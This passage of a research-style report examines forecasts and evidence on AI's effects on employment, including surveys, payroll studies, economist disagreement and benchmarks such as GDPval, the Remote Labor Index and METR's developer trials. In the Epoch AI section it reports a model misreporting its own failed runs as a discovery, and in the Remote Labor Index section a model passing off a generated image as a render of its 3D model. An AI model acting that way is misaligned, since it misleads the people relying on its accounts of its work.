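| 2030 | −0.5% |
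| 2035 | −4% |

The forecast decline is steady, at about half a percentage point a year between 2027 and 2030 and 0.7 points a year after that. It is slightly steeper than in the first round, when Metaculus reported a fall of around 3% by 2035.

A 4% decline sounds mild, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the decade, so the forecast implies nearly 7% fewer jobs than the official projection. If everyone affected kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from about 4% to between 10% and 11%. That is the bottom of the range Amodei gave, reached five years after his deadline. Some people would retire or stop looking, which would make the official rate lower. (One of the five professional forecasters on the project, Ľuboš Saloky, expects employment to fall by about 11% once people who have given up looking are included.)

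Forecasters on the Hub give several reasons to expect slow change before 2030. Many jobs include a lot of small, occasional tasks that AI will take time to learn, and if a person still has to do one essential part of a job, the employer still needs that person. Cheaper services can also attract more customers, as in the story of the small shops that hired their first accountant.

Patrick Molgaard, another professional forecaster, adds that AI-based companies will need several years to displace existing ones. As an example of slow change, he cites the people who developed photographs. Their number took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had already made their work more or less obsolete. But that is about as fast as the decline Amodei forecasts for entry-level office jobs. The example suggests that an occupation can shrink that fast once its work is obsolete, though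 it doesn't show that many occupations would do so at once.

In the first round, forecasters expected the most vulnerable occupations to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least vulnerable to grow by 4.6%. Metaculus defines the most vulnerable as the three kinds of occupation with the lowest forecasts and the least vulnerable as the three with the highest. This guarantees a large difference between the groups, so the figures don't test whether exposure to AI predicts job losses.

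The headline forecasts have other limits. They cover every cause of change in employment, including recessions, and Metaculus has only begun to separate AI's effect by asking what would happen if AI stopped improving. The questions also take much longer to resolve than most of those on which the platform earned its record for accuracy. A single median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree.

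### How much people use AI at work

Most French firms now use AI, but only for a small part of their work. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* ("AI settles into French firms"), report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026. Of firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and most of those described their use as limited or experimental. Only 31% of the firms using it had seen a gain in productivity, or about a fifth of all firms of that size. When asked about the main obstacle to further use, 38% cited a lack of uses for it, the most common answer.

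The French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. The survey represents sectors that make up about half of the French economy, and it relies on managers' descriptions of their firms. A manager may count the firm as a user if two people in sales have tried a chatbot, or may not know how much the staff use one without asking permission.

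The newsletter post *AI: A Normal Technology?* describes another survey of firms that found similarly shallow use. Although 69% of the firms used AI, executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The firms expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7%, while their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

The share of working hours that involve AI is a better measure of diffusion than the share of firms or people who have tried it. Narayanan's slides cite a US estimate that 40% of adults used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimate comes from a 2024 survey, so it predates nearly all AI agents now on sale. The range is wide because people could say only roughly how long they had used AI. According to Metaculus, 15% of US workers used AI every day in May 2026.

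Measures like these will become less informative as agents improve. An accountant who spends an hour with a chatbot adds an hour to the total. If an agent reconciles her accounts overnight and she spends five minutes reading the result, the survey may record only those five minutes. Some people also use AI inside ordinary office software without realising it. A low share of hours was good evidence in 2024 that AI was doing little work, but it might not be in 2028.

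### What has happened to employment

The most detailed evidence on jobs concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for other firms. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

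Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Young people in exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them, and pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use it to help with tasks they still do themselves.

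Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by 4%. These figures are compatible with the gap for young workers, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample and only 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among the young workers in those two groups is about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which is too small to stand out in national unemployment figures.

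The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, the end of Amodei's forecast period. That would be less than the half he warned of but, if AI is the cause, far more than a gradual change that nobody notices.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they discuss three weaknesses in detail:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. By another measure, which compares the most and least exposed groups, the gap is 18 percentage points, and adjusting for education cuts it to 9. The smaller figure is the better one if something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The larger one is better if AI hurts graduates precisely because it is good at what colleges teach.
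- The most exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and had begun to lose that advantage before ChatGPT. They have fallen about 30 points behind since the peak, of which 13 only undid the earlier rise.
- The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey and 13 in the payroll records.

The third problem is less serious for office work than for the economy as a whole. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 21 and 23 points, and disagree mostly about education, health and public administration. But the Census figure for office-based sectors has a wide margin of error, from 7 to 35 points.

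*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a short summary of the study, adds that estimates which allow for overall hiring at each firm now depend more on how the analysis is set up. The three researchers do not know whether the gap will grow, stabilise or reverse. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and UK from 2022.

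The pattern in France is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with many tasks. The analysis covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

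The Banque de France also reports that fewer contracts ended, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The fall in endings makes the results harder to interpret, because when fewer people leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, with or without AI. The comparison between firms is also hard to interpret, because growing firms may be more willing to invest in AI, and their growth could hide any jobs that AI replaces.

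Both the American and the French researchers compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, because a fall in hiring alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause. If employers had cut hiring of young people just as much in the less exposed occupations, a general slump would be the more likely cause.

Denmark provides the best evidence that people can use AI widely without any visible effect on jobs. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. This let them compare people who used chatbots with people who didn't, whereas the American study had to infer use from occupation. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers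 could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The study's main weakness is that its data are old, since the chatbots of 2024 could not carry out a long task alone. The method could also miss young people whom nobody hired, the group most affected in the American and French data.

### Whether AI workers would need less reorganisation

People who expect fast change accept much of this history but think it applies only to tools. An electric motor could not rearrange the machines around it, so people had to reorganise the factory. A drop-in remote worker like the one Aschenbrenner described would take over an existing role. The garden centres could give it the accountant's login, let it read her old emails and have it ask the branch managers about anything unclear.

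theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further. If AI can do anything a person can do, he or she argues, it can also manage other AIs, and companies can automate a missing skill by paying people to let them record it and training the next model on the recordings. On this view the only real disagreement is whether AI will come to cover the full range of human abilities. That understates the case for slow change, because Narayanan and Kapoor's outside limits would still apply to a perfectly able AI. It could redesign the garden centres' accounts in an afternoon, but it could not make the directors sign them, end the software contract early or take the blame for a false tax return.

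Those outside limits delay some organisations more than others. A new company has no old contracts or staff to reorganise, so it could build its accounts around AI from the start and undercut competitors who don't. Molgaard expects that process to take several years in each industry, faster than the four decades electricity took. A hospital or a tax office has no such competitor and could take much longer.

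Revenue is the best evidence that AI is already spreading unusually fast. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion in August 2025, and Todd puts it at $65 billion in September 2026, about thirteen times as much. Electric motors, by contrast, took roughly twenty years to go from supplying 5% of the power used in American factories to supplying half. Revenue is also harder to overstate than survey answers, because people can say they use AI without paying for it.

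The $65 billion is still small next to the work AI might replace. It equals about 0.4% of the roughly $15 trillion a year that American employers pay their workers, and some of it comes from other countries. If AI costs a fifth as much as people for the same work, that revenue could cover work worth about 2% of US pay. Another thirteenfold increase would raise that to 28%, close to the share of work in the last row of the table on Acemoglu's calculation. Growth that fast is hard to sustain, and spending on AI doesn't always bring benefits, since the French firms use it without any gain in productivity. But anyone who expects diffusion to take decades has to expect the growth in spending to slow sharply within a year or two.

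## Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about its effects

Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan would describe the office of 2030 very differently. They might disagree about what AI will be able to do by then, or only about how it will change work. New models should settle a disagreement about capabilities within a few years, but one about effects could last much longer, because firms' use of AI is slow to show up in data on jobs and growth.

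In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this on a panel of economists and found the opposite. Seven months later, Sacher and colleagues compared US adults with Anthropic's staff and got results that fit Cunningham's view better.

### Three scenarios for 2030

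Karger and colleagues work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked how likely each of three scenarios for 2030 was:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
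- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outdoes all freelance programmers, paralegals, customer-service agents and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Every group thought the rapid scenario was the least likely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the groups also gave similar combined probabilities to the moderate and rapid scenarios: 62% from the AI experts, 61% from the economists, 59% from the public and 55% from the superforecasters.

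Participants then forecast economic growth and labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In each cell below, the first figure is the group's median forecast overall and the second is its median if progress is rapid:

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
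| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

The US economy has recently grown by about 2.4% a year, and labour force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists expect participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progresses slowly, mostly because the population is ageing. They expect rapid progress to lower it by another 4.2 points, or around 10 million jobs.

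Their forecasts for office work in the rapid scenario are more surprising. White-collar jobs made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025, and the median economist expects about 20% in 2050, even though AI in this scenario would have been better than any paralegal or clerk for twenty years. The AI experts expect 18% and the superforecasters 16%. If progress is rapid, the economists expect AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030, and unemployment to reach only 6%. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason highly capable AI would raise growth only modestly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

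### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Karger and colleagues measured the spread of the economists' forecasts by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and split it into four parts. An invented example shows how. Three economists forecast growth:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 4% | 2% | 2.4% |
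| Ben | 60% | 4% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Carl | 20% | 8% | 2% | 3.2% |

Ben and Carl have the same overall forecast for different reasons. Ben thinks rapid progress is likelier than Ana does, while Carl thinks it would do more for growth. Suppose that all three are also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of one point, which is a variance of 1. For two economists with equal weight, the steps are:

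1. Uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Each person's variance is 1, so the average is 1 for any pair.
2. Disagreement about effects. Compare two people's forecasts for the same scenario. If progress is rapid, Ana expects 4% and Carl 8%, each two points from their mean, so the variance is 4. The scenario has a 20% chance, so it contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Ana and Ben agree about growth in both scenarios and contribute nothing.
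3. Disagreement about AI. Give both people the pair's average growth for each scenario, so that only their probabilities differ. Ana then expects 2.4% overall and Ben 3.2%, each 0.4 points from their mean, which gives a variance of 0.16. For Ana and Carl it is zero.
4. Uncertainty about which scenario will happen. With the same average growth figures, Ana's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² = 0.64 and Ben's is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2² = 0.96, an average of 0.8. For Ana and Carl, whose average growth differs by four points between scenarios, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 4² = 2.56.

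Karger and colleagues did this for all the economists at once, with slow and moderate merged into a single scenario. These are the shares of the total variance:

| Part | Ana and Ben | Ana and Carl | Real economists, growth to 2030 | Real economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 51% | 23% | 79% | 57% |
| Disagreement about effects | 0% | 18% | 16% | 40% |
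| Uncertainty about the scenario | 41% | 59% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI | 8% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for around fifty times as much of the variance in growth forecasts as disagreement about AI itself. But each economist's own uncertainty is larger than either kind of disagreement. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth typically thinks 1% and 4% are both possible, so two economists with different median forecasts may not disagree much.

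The raw answers show why disagreement about AI progress explains so little of the disagreement about growth. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, a range of 13 percentage points. By their median forecasts, rapid progress adds about one point to growth, so that range changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

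A comparison with LEAP supports the same conclusion. LEAP's respondents in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's participants had, but the two groups' economic forecasts differed little. Because the groups were made up of different people, the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about AI while keeping the same view of the economy.

### How far to trust the result

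The calculation exaggerates disagreement about effects. Ana's overall forecast is 0.8 points below both Ben's and Carl's, but her disagreement with Ben contributes 0.16 and her disagreement with Carl contributes 0.8. The second figure is five times the first because the rapid scenario has a one-in-five chance in their forecasts. At a 14% chance, the ratio would be about seven, far too small to explain a fifty-fold difference.

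"Disagreement about effects" also includes economists' disagreements about ageing, trade wars and immigration, which have little to do with AI. Since 86% of the probability lies outside the rapid scenario, these could account for much of the 16%. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also adds disagreement that belongs elsewhere. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of anything from 17% to 60%, which is a large disagreement about AI, but the calculation counts its consequences as disagreement about effects. This error is probably modest, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are close, at 2.0% and 2.6%.

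The rapid scenario has no upper limit. Two economists who chose it may still disagree about AI, because one may picture AI that only just qualifies and the other something far more capable. The scenario also combines office work with robotics. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because most participants who departed from the description expected faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robots. They also suspect that some participants stayed too close to the historical figures shown beside each question.

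Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours and paid $100 an hour. They excluded 26 of the 147 who didn't meet the criteria for their group. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the economists as "leading", but only two of the 69 came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited, and Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and region. A more serious problem is that the panel contains few people who think like Kokotajlo. A quarter of its members give the rapid scenario 7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. The survey can therefore show what economists disagree about, but not why they disagree with the AI Futures Project.

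### Anthropic's comparison of its staff with the public

The survey by Sacher and colleagues covers people with much more extreme views. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* ("A study of the gap in expectations of AI progress to 2030"; Park, 2026) describes the survey's method. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. Both groups said when they expected AI to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Other questions covered adoption, how much AI would do without supervision, how much time it would save and whether people who lost their jobs would find new ones.

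The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do now, but their expectations for 2030 were far apart:

| | US adults or workers | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
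| Users of AI at work who say it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

Most of the staff expected unemployment above 12% in 2030, whereas most US workers expected about 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026) ("Anthropic's internal survey"). But in both groups, people who thought AI could do more of their own job also forecast higher unemployment, and Zhou's *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (2026) reports that the lines relating the two answers have nearly identical slopes. The staff's line would have been flatter if, for example, they had believed that displaced workers would quickly find other jobs. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups share a rough theory of the labour market and differ mainly in their experience of AI.

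The matching slopes are weaker evidence than they look. Someone who is gloomy about AI may give a high answer to both questions without knowing how one outcome would lead to the other. The two questions also concern different things, since AI could take over an accountant's work while unemployment among everyone else stays low.

Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into the economic model that Anthropic published in September. The median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% using US adults' answers and 17.1% using the staff's. The staff's figure is above the model's most extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15% a year, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between the groups.

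The growth figures can't show whether the groups agree about economics, because Sacher and colleagues applied the same model to both. The model fixes how much growth a given amount of automation produces, so the groups' figures can differ only because of their answers about AI and its use. The public in Karger's survey, asked directly, forecast average growth of 2.4% a year for 2025–2029, or 3.5% with rapid progress. The 5.4% is for 2030 alone, but the gap is still large. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or they expect AI to affect the economy less than it does in Anthropic's model.

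Anthropic's staff are also an unusual group. People who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to join, and staff have larger AI budgets and early access to unreleased models. Their jobs also differ from those of many US workers. US workers in trades, production and transport expected AI to be able to take over the smallest share of their work, while those in technology, business and finance expected more, so the gap between Anthropic's staff and other office workers must be smaller than the gap between 75% and 28%. Peter McCrory, one of the researchers, argues that the staff's views are informative because the company is about a year and a half ahead of the economy in using AI. Anthropic says the staff's answers are not its official forecast.

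The public's answers look fairly reliable. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, and the growth figure was 5.6%, close to August's 5.4%. However, between 12% and 21% of respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

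In both surveys, people expected faster AI progress to mean less work for humans. The surveys reached different conclusions about the source of disagreement partly because Karger and colleagues compared economists with one another, whereas Sacher and colleagues compared ordinary adults with people who build AI. Both conclusions could be right for the people surveyed.

They also allow a third possibility, that the public and Anthropic's staff agree with each other about the labour market but not with economists. In the rapid scenario AI outperforms every clerical worker, yet the median economist expects 6% unemployment in 2030. Most of Anthropic's staff expect more than twice that. The disagreement can't be only about AI, because the economists were told to assume highly capable AI. Karger's AI experts were closer to the economists than to Anthropic's staff, expecting 8% unemployment in the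 rapid scenario, and only by 2050.

Disagreement about AI progress matters more when people expect that progress to have a large effect on growth. In the third step of the calculation, the variance grows with the square of the difference in growth between scenarios. The economists think rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, so their different probabilities for it hardly affect their forecasts. If they thought it would add ten points, the same probabilities would contribute a hundred times as much variance. Someone who expects powerful AI to transform the economy therefore has good reason to see the argument as one about how soon it will arrive, while an economist who expects 3.3% growth with the same AI can change her mind about the date without changing her growth forecast much.

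## Whether success on tests carries over to whole jobs

Forecasters who agree about a model's test scores can still disagree about whether it could do an accountant's job. Those who predict early automation assume that a model that keeps improving on tests will soon be able to do the work. Since 2025, several tests have resembled office work closely enough to check this assumption, and researchers have also measured what happens when programmers use AI on their ordinary projects.

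### What tests leave out

A test needs a clear task and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. For example, a model might have to match a garden centre's bank statement against its ledger. An accountant doing this at work also has to notice if the statement is missing a page. If she values the stock wrongly, she may not find out until the auditor comes a year later.

Test scores can also rise for reasons that don't help an employer. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Many benchmarks also compare new models with older ones rather than with people, so a record score may still be lower than a competent employee's.

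Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and thought it "almost" AGI, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he added that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

### The arithmetic of chained steps

An agent that gets each step of a task right 90% of the time will get all ten steps of a ten-step task right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). It would score 90% on a test of single steps but fail about two-thirds of the jobs that require all ten.

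The usual reply is that models now check and correct their own work. How much this helps depends on how many of their errors they notice. In the table below, the agent redoes each step where it notices an error, once, with the same 90% chance of success:

| Share of its errors the agent notices | Success per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% | 6% |
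| Nine in ten | 98.1% | 83% | 38% |
| All | 99% | 90% | 61% |

So checking can rescue a ten-step task, but a fifty-step task also needs better work in the first place, or more than one retry.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested GPT-5 on OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks with an added instruction to check each document carefully and look at it as an image. GPT-5 went from inspecting its work this way 15% of the time to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred its work to a professional's 5 percentage points more often. That is a useful gain for one paragraph of instructions, but GPT-5 evidently still missed or couldn't fix many errors.

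The table also assumes that a mistake in one step doesn't make the next step harder, which is often untrue in programming. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents that work on the same program over many rounds, and finds that the code gets longer and worse organised as the rounds go on. An agent may pass the tests in one round and still start the next with a worse program.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

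For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a customer from a price list. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals compared a human's version with a model's on 220 of the tasks. They weren't told which was which, though they could sometimes guess from the style.

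In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons with professionals. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good competitors who tied 14% of the time would each win or tie 57%, so GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

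A model that matches professionals on GDPval would not necessarily be able to replace them. GDPval leaves out tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or talking to other people. Its instructions also include everything the model needs to know, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context. An occupation could count as mostly digital with up to 40% of its work done away from the computer, and a model could win every comparison with professionals and still be unable to do that part of the job.

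The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work that clients actually paid for. It consists of 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork, which took an average of 29 hours and cost the clients about $600 each. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. Brand and Burnham compare it with GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents:

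| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly design, video and other media | 29 hours | 4% |

Task length can't explain these differences, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models score much lower on it than on GDPval. One likely reason for the low scores is that the relevant files are mixed in with duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers, as they might be in a real office. But the tasks were also deliberately made hard for models, so the 30% score may understate how well models do ordinary work in those professions.

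Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

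Part of the rise comes from fairer testing. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Later ones had up to 24 hours and over 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The index is also a poor guide to accounting, because it includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, and a model that fails at those may still be able to close a company's books.

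Scale AI found that 35.7% of the early failures involved incomplete or damaged files, which an agent can learn to catch. In a larger share, 45.6%, the work was not good enough for a client, which an AI has more trouble noticing. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human judges and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that should have been produced from its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator instead, and the 3D model was crude. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file and use the software competently, which is difficult for the AI models being judged. The same difficulty limits an agent's ability to check its own work.

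In the index, agents' success rate stays flat, or rises slightly, as projects take people longer. If errors accumulated as in the arithmetic of chained steps, the rate would fall. The models fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some that take people many hours. Hours of human work are therefore a bad measure of how many chances an AI has to go wrong, at least for this kind of work. This counts against the sceptics' argument from chained steps, but also against extending METR's time horizon from programming to other office work.

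### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks like those its staff do, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, one attempt, and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the work against the criteria it would apply to a person.

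The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, so they say this score doesn't mean the work was 65% automated. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

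Again, no model met the standard for employees on any task in the November round, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score nearly the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Hong also found that the models tended to stick with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

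The 17-point gap is good evidence that benchmarks can fail to measure something employers care about. The "none on any task" result is weaker evidence than it seems. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates its chart-making. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will fail all the remaining tasks however good it gets. The test is also small and covers only one employer's unusual work.

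A newer benchmark of professional workflows shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading model scores 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the 122 public tasks.

Such gaps matter because the value of AI's work can jump when it becomes good enough. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours. If an AI drafts it and she spends three hours checking the draft and four repairing it, she saves three hours. If a better draft needs only one hour of repairs, she saves six. Once drafts are so reliable that she stops checking them, she saves all ten, and her employer may start to question whether it still needs her. If a worse draft took eleven hours to check and repair, she would lose an hour by using the AI.

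### METR's trials with programmers

Something like that last case seems to have happened in METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

Economists predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by 39%, AI experts predicted 38%, and the developers predicted 24%. METR reports that tasks took 19% *longer* with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers still thought that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to be careful with self-reported productivity gains, including the figures from Anthropic's staff that the AI Futures Project uses.

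At the time, models were already doing well on programming benchmarks. To reconcile this with the trial's results, METR (2025) gave an agent 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests on about 38% of the tasks, and a benchmark that relied on those tests would have counted these as successes. But when people reviewed the code, they found none of it ready to use. It often worked but lacked documentation or tests of its own, or didn't meet the project's standards.

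METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The results, published in February 2026, point the other way:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

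Neither of the newer results rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, so their recorded hours are unreliable.

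These problems all arose because AI became more useful, or at least more popular. Because of them, the best kind of experiment on this question stopped working just as the answer was changing. METR has no comparable result for the models of late 2026, which are far better than those in either trial.

### More code but no more finished software

In the largest recent study of programming, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard followed 718 firms, rather than individual programmers, as they adopted coding agents. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), the firms wrote about 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more issues, the entries for bugs and new features in their work-tracking software.

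One obstacle was review, since at most firms a colleague has to approve code before it goes into the product. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and looked at them about once a week. If that engineer is already busy, faster coding makes the queue longer. Reviewers also asked for nearly twice as many changes to each submission, although submissions were no bigger than before. This suggests the drafts had got worse, in which case hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem.

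The study can't prove that agents caused any of this, because firms chose when to adopt them. Some firms had also tightened their approval rules after service failures, which could explain part of the increase in requested changes. Completed issues are an imperfect measure too, since a team with agents might attempt bigger ones. And Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, said of a preliminary version covering 500 companies that code quality did not seem to be suffering. (Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineers' work.)

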